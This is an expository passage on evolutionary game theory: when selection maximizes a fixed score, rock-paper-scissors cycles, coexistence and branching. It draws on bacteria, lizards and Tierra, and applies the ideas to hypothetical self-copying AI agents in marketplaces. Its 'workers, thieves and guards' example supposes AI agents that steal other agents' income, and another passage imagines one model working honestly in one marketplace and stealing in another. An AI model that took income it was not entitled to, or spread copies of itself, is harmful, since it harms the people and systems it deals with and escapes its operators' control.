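A third example has a valid score that is neither r nor R0. In each round, every individual of a type leaves a × f^b descendants, where f is 1 in an empty environment and falls towards 0 as crowding increases. The trait a is the number of descendants an individual leaves in an empty environment, and b measures how strongly crowding reduces that number. Each generation lasts one round, so R0 in an empty environment is a and r is ln a. Both favour the type with the larger a.

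The long-run growth rate is ln a + bφ, where φ is the average of ln f over time. Dividing by b, which is positive, leaves the sign unchanged and gives ln(a)/b + φ. Selection therefore maximizes ln(a)/b.

A boom type with a = 8 and b = 3 has a score of 0.69, and a steady type with a = 3 and b = 1 has a score of 1.10, so the steady type should win. When the boom type is resident, its numbers settle where f = 1/2, because 8 × (1/2)³ = 1. A steady newcomer then leaves 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 descendants per round and spreads. When the steady type is resident, f is 1/3, and a boom newcomer leaves only 8 × (1/3)³, or about 0.3. The steady type wins even though the boom type leaves well over twice as many descendants in an empty environment.

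The score identifies the winner even if the population never settles at a constant size, because φ is a long-run average. For some values of a and b, the population fluctuates chaotically. The model also includes a trait c, the amount each individual adds to the crowding, which doesn't appear in the score. An individual that crowds the environment twice as much harms its own type and its rivals through the same f, so selection in this model neither favours nor opposes a higher c.

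### The same agents under a different kind of crowding

So far, crowding has affected the fast and frugal agents through the price. Suppose instead that a platform pays a price of 1 for every job, however many agents offer work, and shuts agents down at random when its servers are crowded. If the shutdown rate is μ, a type's growth rate is e(1 − c) − μ, which is 1.0 − μ for the fast type and 0.7 − μ for the frugal type.

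| | Crowding lowers the price | Crowding raises the removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Environment with fast type resident | price 0.5 | removal rate 1.0 |
| Growth of frugal newcomer | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Environment with frugal type resident | price 0.3 | removal rate 0.7 |
| Growth of fast newcomer | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Score that selection maximizes | −c | e(1 − c) |
| Winner | frugal | fast |

The traits e and c and the growth rates in an empty market are the same in both columns. Only the feedback differs, and that difference reverses the result. A developer could therefore measure everything about two AI agents in isolation and still be unable to say which would displace the other without information about the platform.

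Each column has a valid score, so claim (b) holds in both. But only removal feedback supports the idea that selection favours the fastest replicators. Under price feedback, selection favours agents that can keep running on the least income, even if they copy themselves slowly.

### Growth before the market fills

Before the environment fills up, the two kinds of crowding look alike. At a price of 1 and with no removals, the fast type grows at 1.0 a month and the frugal type at 0.7. The ratio of fast to frugal agents therefore grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, in ten months.

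Whether the fast type keeps its lead depends on how growth stops. Under removal feedback, crowding subtracts the same amount from both growth rates, so the ratio keeps rising at a rate of 0.3 a month after the servers fill. Under price feedback, the ratio changes at a rate of p − 0.7, where p is the price. Once the price has fallen to 0.5, the ratio falls at a rate of 0.2 a month, which would erase the twentyfold lead in 15 months. As the price approaches 0.3, the rate of decline approaches 0.4 a month.

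A market that keeps expanding can prolong the advantage of fast copying. Suppose that demand grows at a steady rate g and the population of fast agents grows with it. The price then settles at 0.5 + g/2, high enough for the fast type to keep pace with demand. A frugal newcomer grows at 0.2 + g/2, so it gains share only if that exceeds g, which requires g to be below 0.4 a month. If demand grows faster than that, which means doubling about every seven weeks, the fast type wins for as long as the expansion lasts.

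### Tests with bacteria

Microbiologists can study competition for one resource in a *chemostat*, a vessel that receives fresh nutrient solution at a constant rate and loses fluid at the same rate. The outflow carries away cells of every species at the dilution rate D, the fraction of the vessel's contents that it replaces per unit of time. If a species grows at a maximum rate μ when nutrient is abundant and at half that rate when the concentration is K, its break-even concentration is

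λ = KD/(μ − D),

as *Sensitivity and Bifurcation Analysis of a DAE Model* (2018) sets out. A species with a high maximum growth rate can still have a high break-even concentration if K is large. Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman proved in 1977 that, in this model, the species with the lowest λ displaces the others.

Hansen and Hubbell tested the prediction in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition* (*Science*, 1980). They used bacteria that cannot make the amino acid tryptophan and supplied it as the limiting nutrient. They measured each strain's growth separately, calculated the strain's break-even concentration, and then grew strains together in pairs. The dilution rate was 0.06 per hour in the first contest and 0.075 in the other two.

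| Contest | Strain | μ (per hour) | K (µg per litre) | λ (µg per litre) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Escherichia coli* C-8 | 0.81 | 3.0 | 0.24 | won |
| 1 | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* PAO283 | 0.91 | 310 | 21.9 | lost |
| 2 | C-8, drug-sensitive | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.14 | won |
| 2 | C-8, drug-resistant | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | lost |
| 3 | C-8, drug-sensitive, with drug | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.20 | coexisted |
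| 3 | C-8, drug-resistant, with drug | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | coexisted |

In the first contest, the strain with the lower maximum growth rate won because its break-even concentration was about 90 times lower. In the second, the winner had both the higher maximum growth rate and the lower break-even concentration, so the result doesn't help decide between the two scores. For the third, Hansen and Hubbell added the antibiotic nalidixic acid, which slowed the sensitive strain enough to make the break-even concentrations almost equal. The resistant strain could now grow about two thirds faster on abundant tryptophan, but it did not displace the sensitive one. This is strong evidence against maximum growth rate as the score, although no experiment of limited length can rule out a very slow displacement.

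The break-even concentration is a fixed score only at a fixed dilution rate. If one species has μ = 1 and K = 10 and another has μ = 0.5 and K = 3, their break-even concentrations at D = 0.1 are 1.1 and 0.75, so the second species wins. At D = 0.4 they are 6.7 and 12, so the first wins. An experimenter can therefore change the winner by raising the dilution rate, and a platform might do the same by shutting down more of its agents.

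Epidemiologists have applied similar equations to strains of a disease, with uninfected hosts as the resource, but have usually predicted that the strain with the highest R0 in an uninfected population wins. Smith and Thieme (2013), in *Chemostats and Epidemics*, showed that this rule and the break-even rule agree if the strains' infection rates respond to the supply of hosts in the same proportions. Otherwise, the two rules can disagree, and the break-even level correctly predicts the winner.

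The following example meets their conditions. Let x be the number of uninfected hosts as a fraction of the number before the epidemic. One case of strain A causes 10x/(1 + 4x) further cases, and one case of strain B causes 5x/(1 + x). When every host is uninfected, a case of A causes 2 further cases and a case of B causes 2.5, so B has the higher R0. But A can persist when only one sixth of the original number remain uninfected, while B needs one quarter. Strain A therefore wins by reducing the number of uninfected hosts below the level that B needs.

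The break-even rule has limits too. Smith and Thieme noted that mathematicians had proved it for many forms of growth, but not for every case in which more resource means faster growth and species die at different rates. The rule also assumes that the resource level settles. *Analysis of a Functional Response with Prey-Density Dependent Handling Time* (Berardo and Geritz, 2021) describes how two predators can coexist on one prey when population sizes cycle. The predator that spends longer on each catch does better while prey is scarce, and the quicker one does better while prey is plentiful.

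### Six kinds of crowding and one life history

A valid score still leaves much unpredicted. A companion paper, *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008), examined how long an organism should grow before it starts to reproduce. Juveniles mature at age T, and adults then produce offspring at a rate of T − 1, so adults that matured later reproduce faster. But juveniles may die before they mature. The model has six versions, which differ only in the effect of crowding.

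The formulas in the 1996 paper give the ages at maturity below for a juvenile death rate of 0.25. The adult death rates are the values before crowding has any effect, and the ages are those a biologist would observe in a settled population.

| Effect of crowding | Selection maximizes | Age at maturity, adult death rate 0.5 | Age at maturity, adult death rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds equally to juvenile and adult death rates | r | 3.6 | 4.7 |
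| Adds to adult death rate | R0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Divides reproduction rate | R0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Delays maturity by a fixed time | R0 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Multiplies age at maturity | ln((T − 1)/adult death rate)/T | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Adds to juvenile death rate | ln((T − 1)/adult death rate)/T | 3.2 | 4.6 |

(In the last column but two, r, R0 and T refer to the uncrowded environment.)

A higher adult death rate goes with later maturity in two versions, earlier maturity in two others and no change in the rest. Selection maximizes the same expression in the last two rows, but the ages move in opposite directions. Where crowding adds to the adult death rate, the population grows until that rate reaches about 1.15, whatever its starting value. A biologist comparing settled populations would therefore find no variation in adult mortality to relate to age at maturity.

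Laboratory measurements can also be misleading. If crowding delays maturity by a fixed time, the evolved organism would mature at age 5.0 in an uncrowded laboratory but at 8.3 in the field. Metz and colleagues concluded that an optimization principle is "technically helpful, biologically very restrictive" and usually has no further biological meaning.

### When one number is not enough

The sign condition can fail even if the environment changes in only one respect. For the agents with incompatible message formats, the environment varies only in the share of agents using format A. A rise in that share helps users of format A and harms users of format B, so no single measure of environmental quality can apply to both groups.

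More often, the condition fails because competitors change the environment in several ways. Suppose fast agents flood the market and lower the price, while frugal agents work slowly, fill the servers and raise the removal rate. When fast agents are resident, the price is 0.5 and a frugal newcomer grows at 0.2. When frugal agents are resident, the price is 1 and the removal rate is 0.7, so a fast newcomer grows at 0.3. Each type can invade the other, so a fixed score would have to rank the fast type both above and below the frugal one.

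Small changes to a model can remove its optimization principle. The slides by Metz and colleagues give three versions of a disease model in which strains differ in how readily they infect hosts and how quickly they kill them. In the first, crowding raises the death rate of all hosts in proportion to the number of uninfected hosts. Selection then minimizes that number, and a fixed score exists. In the second, the death rate rises with the square of that number. Additional uninfected hosts then help a strain up to a point, which differs between strains, and harm it beyond that point, so there is no fixed score. In the third, infected hosts also contribute to the crowding. A strain's growth then depends separately on the numbers of infected and uninfected hosts, and again there is no fixed score.

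Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, called the conditions for an optimization principle "degenerate", a mathematical term they explained as "infinitely rare". They argued that biologists should expect realistic models to have no such principle. Models with a valid score are common in the literature, but Metz and colleagues attributed this to how biologists construct their models, deliberately or not.

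Few of all possible equations meet the condition, but many real populations might still come close. If agents in some marketplace affect each other almost entirely through the price, we could predict the winner of most contests from their break-even prices. These predictions would be unreliable mainly for types with nearly equal break-even prices, where a small additional effect could change the sign of a newcomer's growth rate.

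## Cycles in which no type is best

In a market that almost meets the sign condition, fixed scores still predict most contests. In other populations, every pair of types has a clear winner but no type is best overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. Mats Gyllenberg and Robert Service proved that whenever no fixed score exists, the types include either such a cycle or a pair in which neither can invade the other. Both show up in a pairwise invasibility plot, so we can look for them without knowing the prices, servers or other details of the environment.

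### The theorem

A fixed score for each type gives an invasibility plot its mirror-image pattern of signs, called *sign-antisymmetry*. It also gives the plot *sign-transitivity*, which means that if Y's invasion fitness among Xs is at least zero, and Z's among Ys is at least zero, then Z's among Xs is at least zero. This follows because if Z's score is at least Y's, and Y's is at least X's, then Z's is at least X's.

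Gyllenberg and colleagues state the theorem as follows. If no optimization principle exists, then under mild conditions the available types include at least one of these:

- a pair that keep each other out, with s_X(Y) < 0 and s_Y(X) ≤ 0;
- a weak rock-paper-scissors cycle, with s_X(Y) ≥ 0, s_Y(Z) ≥ 0 and s_Z(X) > 0.

In a full cycle all three values are positive, while in a weak cycle up to two of them can be zero. Stable coexistence therefore counts as a weak cycle. If X and Y can each invade the other, the sequence is X, X, Y, because X has zero invasion fitness in a population of X. The converse of the theorem also holds, so a single such pair or cycle rules out a score for the whole set of types.

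When the list of types is finite, the mild conditions always hold and the theorem is easy to check. If there are no excluding pairs and no weak cycles, we can score each type by the number of types it can invade. Among the agents that check their work, those with two checks can invade all four other types, so they score 4. Agents with three checks score 3, those with one check score 2, those with four score 1 and those with none score 0. Their break-even prices give the same order.

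When there are infinitely many types, they can have a consistent ranking that cannot be represented by giving each type a single number. This happens, for example, when reliability and speed can each take any value in a range, the more reliable type always wins, and speed decides between equally reliable types. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that a small change in either the resident's or the newcomer's traits changes invasion fitness only slightly, and that some countable list of types comes arbitrarily close to every possible type.

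Transitivity is hard to see in a plot, so Gyllenberg and colleagues also describe a visual test. For each resident, list the types that can invade it or at least do equally well against it. If a score exists, then for any two lists, one contains the other. For the agents that check their work, the list for the resident with no checks contains all five types, the list for the resident with four checks contains four, and so on down to one. If neither of two lists contains the other, some newcomer succeeds against the first resident but fails against the second, while another newcomer does the reverse. These four results form the corners of a rectangle in the plot, with successes at two opposite corners and failures at the other two. A score exists exactly when the plot has mirror symmetry and contains no such rectangle.

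### Workers, thieves and guards

A hypothetical marketplace has three types of AI agent. Workers do jobs for pay, thieves take workers' income, and guards do jobs but also pay to resist theft. All agents turn earnings into copies at the same rate, and crowding removes agents of every type equally. A newcomer's invasion fitness is then its earnings minus the resident's. The table gives monthly earnings, with invasion fitness in brackets.

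| Newcomer | Among workers | Among thieves | Among guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1.0 (0) | 0.4 (−0.1) | 1.0 (+0.1) |
| Thief | 1.3 (+0.3) | 0.5 (0) | 0.4 (−0.5) |
| Guard | 0.9 (−0.1) | 0.7 (+0.2) | 0.9 (0) |

Thieves can invade workers because they find plenty to steal. Once thieves are common, guards can invade because they keep more of their income. Once guards have replaced the thieves, workers can invade because they don't pay for protection that is no longer needed. The three invasion fitnesses are +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, in that order.

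A fixed score would have to rank thieves above workers, guards above thieves and workers above guards. The workers' score would then have to exceed itself, so no such score exists.

Each pair still has a clear winner, so the table passes the mirror-symmetry test. It fails the rectangle test because workers can persist among workers but not among thieves, while guards succeed among thieves but not among workers.

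The winner therefore depends on which types are available. Thieves take over if a platform bans guards, workers if it bans thieves, and guards if it bans workers. A test of only workers and guards would show that workers win, but not that guards are an inferior design.

Metz and Geritz (2016) pointed out in *Frequency dependence 3.0* that cycles can arise when only one quantity in the environment varies, if more of it doesn't always help or always harm. Theft, wages and security don't all have to vary separately. For example, network traffic might be light when type A is resident, moderate under B and heavy under C. Suppose B grows in light traffic and declines in heavy traffic, C grows in moderate traffic and declines in light traffic, and A grows in heavy traffic and declines in moderate traffic. Then B replaces A, C replaces B and A replaces C. An increase from light to moderate traffic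 harms A, but a further increase to heavy traffic helps it.

### Whether the mix settles

If new types arrived one at a time, workers, thieves and guards would replace one another indefinitely. If all three are present together, their shares may instead settle. The usual model for this is the *replicator equation*, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary game dynamics*, describe in detail. For a type with share x and earnings f in a population with average earnings f̄, it is

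dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A type thus gains share when it earns more than average. Agents meet at random, so a worker earns 1.0w + 0.4t + 1.0g, where w, t and g are the shares of workers, thieves and guards. Subtracting the resident's earnings from each column of the table doesn't change the equation, because it lowers every type's earnings and the average by the same amount. We can therefore use the invasion fitnesses directly.

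Hofbauer and Sigmund give a theorem from 1980 that the mix in a cycle of three types settles if the product of the three gains exceeds the product of the three losses. Here the product of the gains is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 and the product of the losses is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the mix settles.

We can see why the products matter by following one turn of the cycle, with approximate numbers:

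1. Workers have just replaced guards, and one agent in a million is a thief. Growing at 0.3 a month, thieves need about 46 months to become common. Guards decline at 0.1 a month during that time and fall to about one agent in 100.
2. Thieves are now dominant. Guards grow at 0.2 a month and become common after about 23 months, while workers fall to about one in ten.
3. Guards are now dominant. Workers grow at 0.1 a month and become common after another 23 months. Thieves decline at 0.5 a month and fall to about one in 100,000.

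Thieves are ten times as common at this low point as at the previous one, so the swings are getting smaller. In general, if thieves start at a share of ε, one turn of the cycle takes them to ε raised to the power 0.005/0.006. The exponent is below 1 because the losses have the smaller product, so the thieves' low point rises with each turn.

The shares eventually settle at about 47% workers, 25% thieves and 28% guards, and every type then earns 0.85 a month. Near this mix, each cycle takes almost five years and reduces the swings by only about 8%, so an observer might well think the swings were permanent.

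The result reverses if thieves earn 0.2 among guards instead of 0.4. The last loss becomes 0.7 and the product of the losses becomes 0.007. Thieves that start at one in a million now fall to one in ten million after a turn, and to fewer still after the next. In the equation no share reaches zero, and each type dominates for increasingly long periods. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that even the long-run average shares may then fail to converge, in which case a forecaster has nothing stable to predict.

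In a real market, the number of agents is finite and one type soon dies out. The winner between the other two is always the type that the extinct one could have displaced. If thieves disappear first, for example, workers win. The final survivor therefore depends on which type disappears first, which may be a matter of chance.

The product rule also holds outside the replicator equation. *Persistence in fluctuating environments for interacting structured populations* (2013) derives the same condition for a model in which three types compete across several patches of habitat and their payoffs vary at random. All three persist if the product of the positive invasion rates is larger than the product of the negative ones.

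But the rule relies on earnings changing in proportion to the shares of the types. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) adds an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when few of their own type are around. A strong Allee effect can make the even mix unstable although wins slightly outweigh losses. A weak one, combined with crowding, can make that mix stable although losses outweigh wins.

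Small populations are another exception. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), when a population is below a critical size, chance pushes it towards losing types, and one type is likely to take over quickly. With four types, even the behavior of the basic equation is hard to predict. Hofbauer and Sigmund report chaotic changes in the types' shares in simulations, and they consider a complete classification of the possible outcomes out of reach.

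### Why a faster invader may not gain

When types compete on a fixed score, a type that raises its score improves its prospects, but in a cycle an improvement may benefit a different type.

Suppose thieves become better at stealing and earn 1.6 among workers instead of 1.3, which doubles their invasion fitness there from 0.3 to 0.6. The mix still settles, but at 35% workers, 25% thieves and 40% guards. Thieves gain no share, while the guards' share rises by almost half. All types still earn 0.85.

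Workers earn 0.1 more than guards when they meet a worker or a guard, and 0.3 less when they meet a thief, so the two types do equally well only when thieves make up a quarter of the population. If thieves are more common than that, guards increase relative to workers, and the thieves' income then falls. The one-quarter share doesn't depend on what thieves earn, so greater skill at theft cannot raise it.

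*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a related result for three-type cycles in which a type's gain from each encounter equals its victim's loss. At equilibrium, each type's share of the population is proportional to the rate at which its victim invades the next type. For example, if type 1 invades type 2 at a rate of 2, while type 2 invades type 3 and type 3 invades type 1 at a rate of 1, then types 1 and 2 each make up a quarter of the population and type 3 makes up half. Type 1's faster invasion mainly benefits type 3, which invades type 1.

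The argument that selection favours the fastest replicators fails in such a population, even though selection is always acting. A type that can multiply quickly at a rival's expense may just end up supporting more of the agents that exploit it.

### Bacteria in flasks and on plates

In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested whether three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that displace one another in a cycle could persist together. Strain C produces colicin, a toxin that kills the sensitive strain S but not the resistant strain R. Resistance slows growth because the altered cell surface also takes up nutrients less well. In liquid, R grew 0.59 times as fast as S but 1.91 times as fast as C, which is slowed by carrying the toxin genes. S therefore displaces R, R displaces C, and C kills S.

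The biologists grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, in three treatments with three replicates each. In the first, the bacteria lived in shaken flasks, where each cell's products could reach every other cell. In the second, they grew on plates. Each day the biologists pressed the plate onto velvet and the velvet onto a fresh plate, which transferred the bacteria without changing their positions. The third treatment also used plates, but the biologists pressed each one onto the velvet several times at different angles to mix the strains.

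On the undisturbed plates, all three strains remained abundant. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, S and C fell below detectable levels, and only R remained. The bacteria on the mixed plates also grew on a surface, so liquid did not cause this difference.

A simulation on a grid of 250 by 250 sites suggests how this happened. When cells affected only their immediate neighbours, patches of each strain moved across the grid as one strain displaced another, and all three persisted. When every cell affected every other, C quickly killed all the S cells, and R then displaced C, with no S cells left to displace R.

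Photographs of the plates showed R advancing into patches of C, and C into patches of S. They could not show S advancing into R, because the two strains looked alike. The biologists inferred this step from the fact that S did not steadily decline. They also had to stop after a week, because new resistant mutants were arising from S. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a cycle can preserve three types when interactions are local, but it gives little indication of how long they would last.

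Evidence from outside the laboratory is less settled. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported that Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley had found signs of a similar cycle among *E. coli* strains in mouse intestines, but that some researchers remained unconvinced.

For AI agents, an open marketplace in which any agent can deal with any other is like the flask, and a set of separate company networks is like the undisturbed plate. If agents formed a cycle like the bacteria's, connecting the networks could eliminate types that had long coexisted.

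### The side-blotched lizard

The best-known cycle in nature involves male side-blotched lizards in California. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) uses it as its first example and reproduces part of the original paper by Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996). Males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and defend large territories, blue males defend smaller ones, and yellow males hold no territory but sneak onto other males' territories.

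From 1990 to 1995, Sinervo and Lively followed the lizards on a sandstone outcrop 250 metres long, where 62 to 127 males lived each year from 1991. They mapped home ranges and estimated each male's success from the number of females living on his range, counting a female as a fraction if her range overlapped those of several males. Blue males were most common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

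The effects of neighbours fitted this sequence. In 1993, an orange male gained sole access to 1.10 females for each blue neighbour. In 1995, an orange male lost a share of 0.55 females to each yellow neighbour. Blue males gained a share of 0.25 females for each yellow neighbour. These estimates come from different years and measure success in different ways, so we can't multiply them to test whether the mix of types should settle.

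Six years covered only about one turn of the cycle, so the pattern could have been a coincidence. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* later confirmed the basic pattern using records from 1990 to 2013 and data from experimental populations.

Sinervo and Lively's model treated the three colours as inherited types, but later genetic work has changed that interpretation. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found that orange and blue males differ in the DNA that regulates one gene, but that yellow males appear to have the same genetic background as blue ones. Conditions during a male's life seem to determine whether he becomes blue or yellow. Corl told The New York Times (2026) that males may turn blue only if they gain territory, though this is still speculation.

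The lizard cycle therefore involves two heritable types rather than three, and one of them can follow either of two strategies. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, this arrangement preserved the colours better than three separate gene variants did. AI agents could easily have the same flexibility. A single model might work honestly in one marketplace and steal in another, and we would then learn little about which models were spreading by counting workers and thieves.

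### Parasites in Tierra

Self-copying computer programs have produced similar conflicts. In 1991, the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs competed for memory and processor time. He started it with one self-copying program of 80 instructions and let errors alter the copies. Nobody scored the programs. When memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that made many errors.

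Parasites soon appeared. One had only 45 instructions and lacked the code for copying, but it could run the copying code of a neighbouring program. Because it had less to copy, it multiplied quickly while hosts were common. Hosts that resisted the parasites then spread, and new parasites evolved that could evade the resistance. Some hosts captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

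A parasite of this kind has no useful growth rate of its own, because it can't copy itself in empty memory but can outgrow hosts when it is among them. Ray's results therefore show that a self-copying program's success can depend on which other programs are present.

The sequence of hosts and parasites is weaker evidence for a cycle. It would be a cycle only if the original host displaced the resistant ones once parasites had become rare, for example because resistance slowed copying. Otherwise, it is an arms race, in which each new type beats the last and the old ones cannot return.

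### Rating AI agents

Developers often summarize an AI agent's performance against others in a single number. Many comparisons of AI models use the Elo rating from chess or something close to it. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If A is rated d points above B, A's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, and B beats C in 90%. Each result corresponds to a gap of about 382 Elo points, so A should be rated about 763 points above C and beat it in almost 99% of games. But if the three agents form a cycle, C beats A in 90% of games. When all three play each other equally often, each wins half its games and they receive equal ratings. The ratings then predict an even contest in every match, although one agent wins 90% of the games in each pairing.

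The ratings also depend on who takes part. If 80% of the opponents that A, B and C face are copies of B, and 10% each are copies of A and C, then A wins 78% of its games, B 50% and C 22%. If 80% are copies of C instead, and 10% each are copies of A and B, then B wins 78%, C 50% and A 22%, so A drops from first to last without changing. A developer could raise A's rating by entering many copies of B.

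Researchers who train AI to play games have long dealt with such cycles. An agent that practises only against its latest version may learn to beat it but forget how to beat earlier ones, so training can keep returning to the same strategies. Partly for this reason, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained against a league of past and specialized opponents. In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed rating each agent against a mix of opponents balanced so that adding copies of an agent would not change the ratings.

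In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The trained program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, but human amateurs could easily beat the trained program. KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a cycle, and no rating system that gives each player a single number could predict all three results.

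Cycles can also arise from the way people score AI models. Yi Xu, Laura Ruis and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models used as judges sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a model's rank depended on which baseline model the judge compared it with. Comparing every model with every other gave more reliable rankings, though this averages over the cycles without removing them.

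None of these results measures selection directly, because winning a game or scoring well on a benchmark is not the same as being copied. They matter for selection when companies use ratings to choose which agents to run. If the agents' wins are cyclic, the top-rated agent is the one that does best against the current mix of agents, and that mix changes as the agent spreads. A full table of results between pairs of agents would show the cycle. A forecaster would need that table, or the matching table of invasion fitnesses, to work out what happens next.

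## How types come to coexist, exclude each other or split

A fixed score fails in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, even though every pair of types has a clear winner. It also fails if even one pair has no clear winner, either because each type can invade the other or because each can keep the other out. Whether such pairs occur depends largely on how many separate ways competitors can affect one another.

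### Environmental dimension

The *environmental dimension* is the number of independent quantities through which competitors affect one another's growth. This dimension is one in the original market of fast and frugal agents, because agents affect each other only through the price. If agents also crowd the servers and so raise the removal rate, the dimension is two.

A simple count can be too high, so Lion and Metz (2018), in *Beyond R0 maximisation*, use an *effective* dimension, which counts only the quantities that independently affect whether a type grows or shrinks. Suppose a disease infects two classes of host that differ only in how easily they catch it. The numbers of uninfected hosts in the two classes can vary separately, but a strain's growth depends only on a weighted total of them, so the effective dimension is one. It is also one for a parasite that must alternate between two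 host species, because its growth depends only on the product of the two host densities.

The dimension limits how many types can coexist at steady numbers, because each type must have zero growth in the environment they create together. If the price p is the only quantity, the fast type's growth is zero at p = 0.5 and the frugal type's at p = 0.3, so no price satisfies both. If there is also a removal rate m, the fast type's growth is zero when m = 2(p − 0.5) and the frugal type's is zero when m = p − 0.3. Both conditions hold at p = 0.7 and m = 0.4.

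A third type could coexist with them at equilibrium only if it broke even at exactly the same point. A type with a speed of 1.5 and a break-even price of 0.4 would grow there at 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.4 = +0.05, so it could invade, but the numbers of all three types could not then settle. In general, k quantities allow at most k types to coexist at equilibrium, barring exact coincidences. Kisdi and Geritz (2016) studied how communities that already hold this maximum evolve.

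The limit applies only to populations whose sizes have settled. Two predators can share one prey if their numbers cycle. A high dimension also doesn't guarantee coexistence. A platform that pays separate prices for translation, programming and bookkeeping has at least three quantities that agents can affect, but one type might still do all three jobs best.

### Two feedbacks at once

With both feedbacks in place, an agent's growth rate is e(p − c) − m, which is 2(p − 0.5) − m for the fast type and (p − 0.3) − m for the frugal type. The outcome depends on the price and removal rate each type creates when alone.

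| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast type alone | p = 0.6, m = 0.2 | p = 0.8, m = 0.6 |
| Growth of frugal newcomer | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Frugal type alone | p = 0.8, m = 0.5 | p = 0.6, m = 0.3 |
| Growth of fast newcomer | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Outcome | both persist | the first to arrive stays |

Market A is like the earlier case in which fast agents flood the market and frugal agents fill the servers. Market B might arise if the fast agents take up most of the server space and the frugal ones undercut everyone's prices.

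The price explains both results. At any removal rate, the fast type grows faster than the frugal type when the price is above 0.7 and more slowly when it is below. In market A, fast agents push the price below 0.7 when they are common, which favours frugal agents. When frugal agents are common, removals stop their growth while the price is still above 0.7, which favours fast agents, so each type does better when it is rare. In market B, each type moves the price to a level where it outgrows the other, so whichever type is common stays common.

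Suppose an empty market has a price of 1 and a removal rate of 0, and each added agent of a given type changes them by fixed amounts. Market A then settles at p = 0.7 and m = 0.4, with the fast type at about 44% of the number it would reach alone and the frugal type at about 63%. In market B the two types could also balance at that price and removal rate, but the balance is unstable. A slight shift towards fast agents raises the price above 0.7, which favours fast agents further.

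Ecologists call the outcome in market B a *priority effect*. To predict it, a forecaster would need to know the traits of both types and which arrived first. A few frugal agents could never displace an established population of fast ones, but launching enough of them to change the price and the removal rate might.

### Evolutionary branching

The two types in market A were different from the start. Selection can also produce coexisting types from a single one, through a process called *evolutionary branching*. Selection first moves the population in small steps to some trait value, then splits it there into two diverging types. Geritz and colleagues set out the conditions under which this happens.

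Biologists call the slope D(x) of invasion fitness the *selection gradient*, and a trait value x* where it is zero a *singular point*. Branching happens at a singular point that meets two conditions on the second derivatives of invasion fitness:

- ∂²s/∂y² > 0. Invasion fitness then curves upwards around the resident, so newcomers with slightly higher or slightly lower trait values can both invade.
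- ∂²s/∂x² > ∂²s/∂y². Populations near x* then move towards it.

If the population approaches x* but ∂²s/∂y² is negative, x* resists nearby newcomers and evolution by small steps stops there.

A fixed score rules out branching. Metz and Geritz show that with such a score, the two second derivatives of s at a singular point have the same size and opposite signs. A point that attracts nearby populations must then have a negative ∂²s/∂y², so newcomers close to that point cannot invade a population at it.

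For an example, suppose that agents differ in a trait x, which describes how technical their preferred jobs are. If only type x were present, the market would support K(x) agents. Demand is greatest for jobs of middling difficulty, so K is highest at x = 0. Two types compete for the same customers to a degree a(x − y), which is 1 for identical types and falls as they become more different. A rare newcomer y then has invasion fitness

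s_x(y) = r[1 − K(x)a(x − y)/K(y)],

where r is the growth rate in an empty market. The fraction compares the competition that the newcomer meets with the amount that would stop its growth.

If both curves are Gaussian (bell-shaped), with a standard deviation of 2 for K and 1 for a, then K(x) is proportional to exp(−x²/8) and a(x − y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The selection gradient is −rx/4, which points towards 0 from both sides. For example, if the resident is at 2, a newcomer at 1.9 grows at about 0.05r. Once the newcomer is resident, the old type shrinks at about 0.04r and cannot return. A series of such replacements brings the population towards 0, where K is highest.

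At that point, a newcomer at 1 has a market about 12% smaller than the resident's, but each resident competes with it only 61% as strongly as with another resident. The newcomer's growth rate is r(1 − 0.607/0.882), or about 0.31r, and a newcomer at −1 does equally well. The second derivatives are 3r/4 for the newcomer's trait and 5r/4 for the resident's, so both conditions hold. Selection has brought the population to a fitness minimum, where every available alternative would grow faster than the resident.

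The split then begins with small differences. Types at 0.1 and −0.1 each grow at about 0.02r when rare in a population of the other, so they coexist. When both are resident, a newcomer at 0.2 grows at about 0.01r, while one at 0 shrinks at about 0.004r. The outer types replace the inner ones, and the two branches move apart. The type at 0 has the highest K, but it can't return at this stage.

With these curves, the population can branch only if a is narrower than K. If a had a width of 3 instead of 1, competition would depend less on similarity. A newcomer at 1 would then shrink at 0.07r among residents at 0, and the population would stay at 0, where K is highest. A forecaster who watched only the approach to 0 might expect this outcome in both cases and conclude that selection maximizes K.

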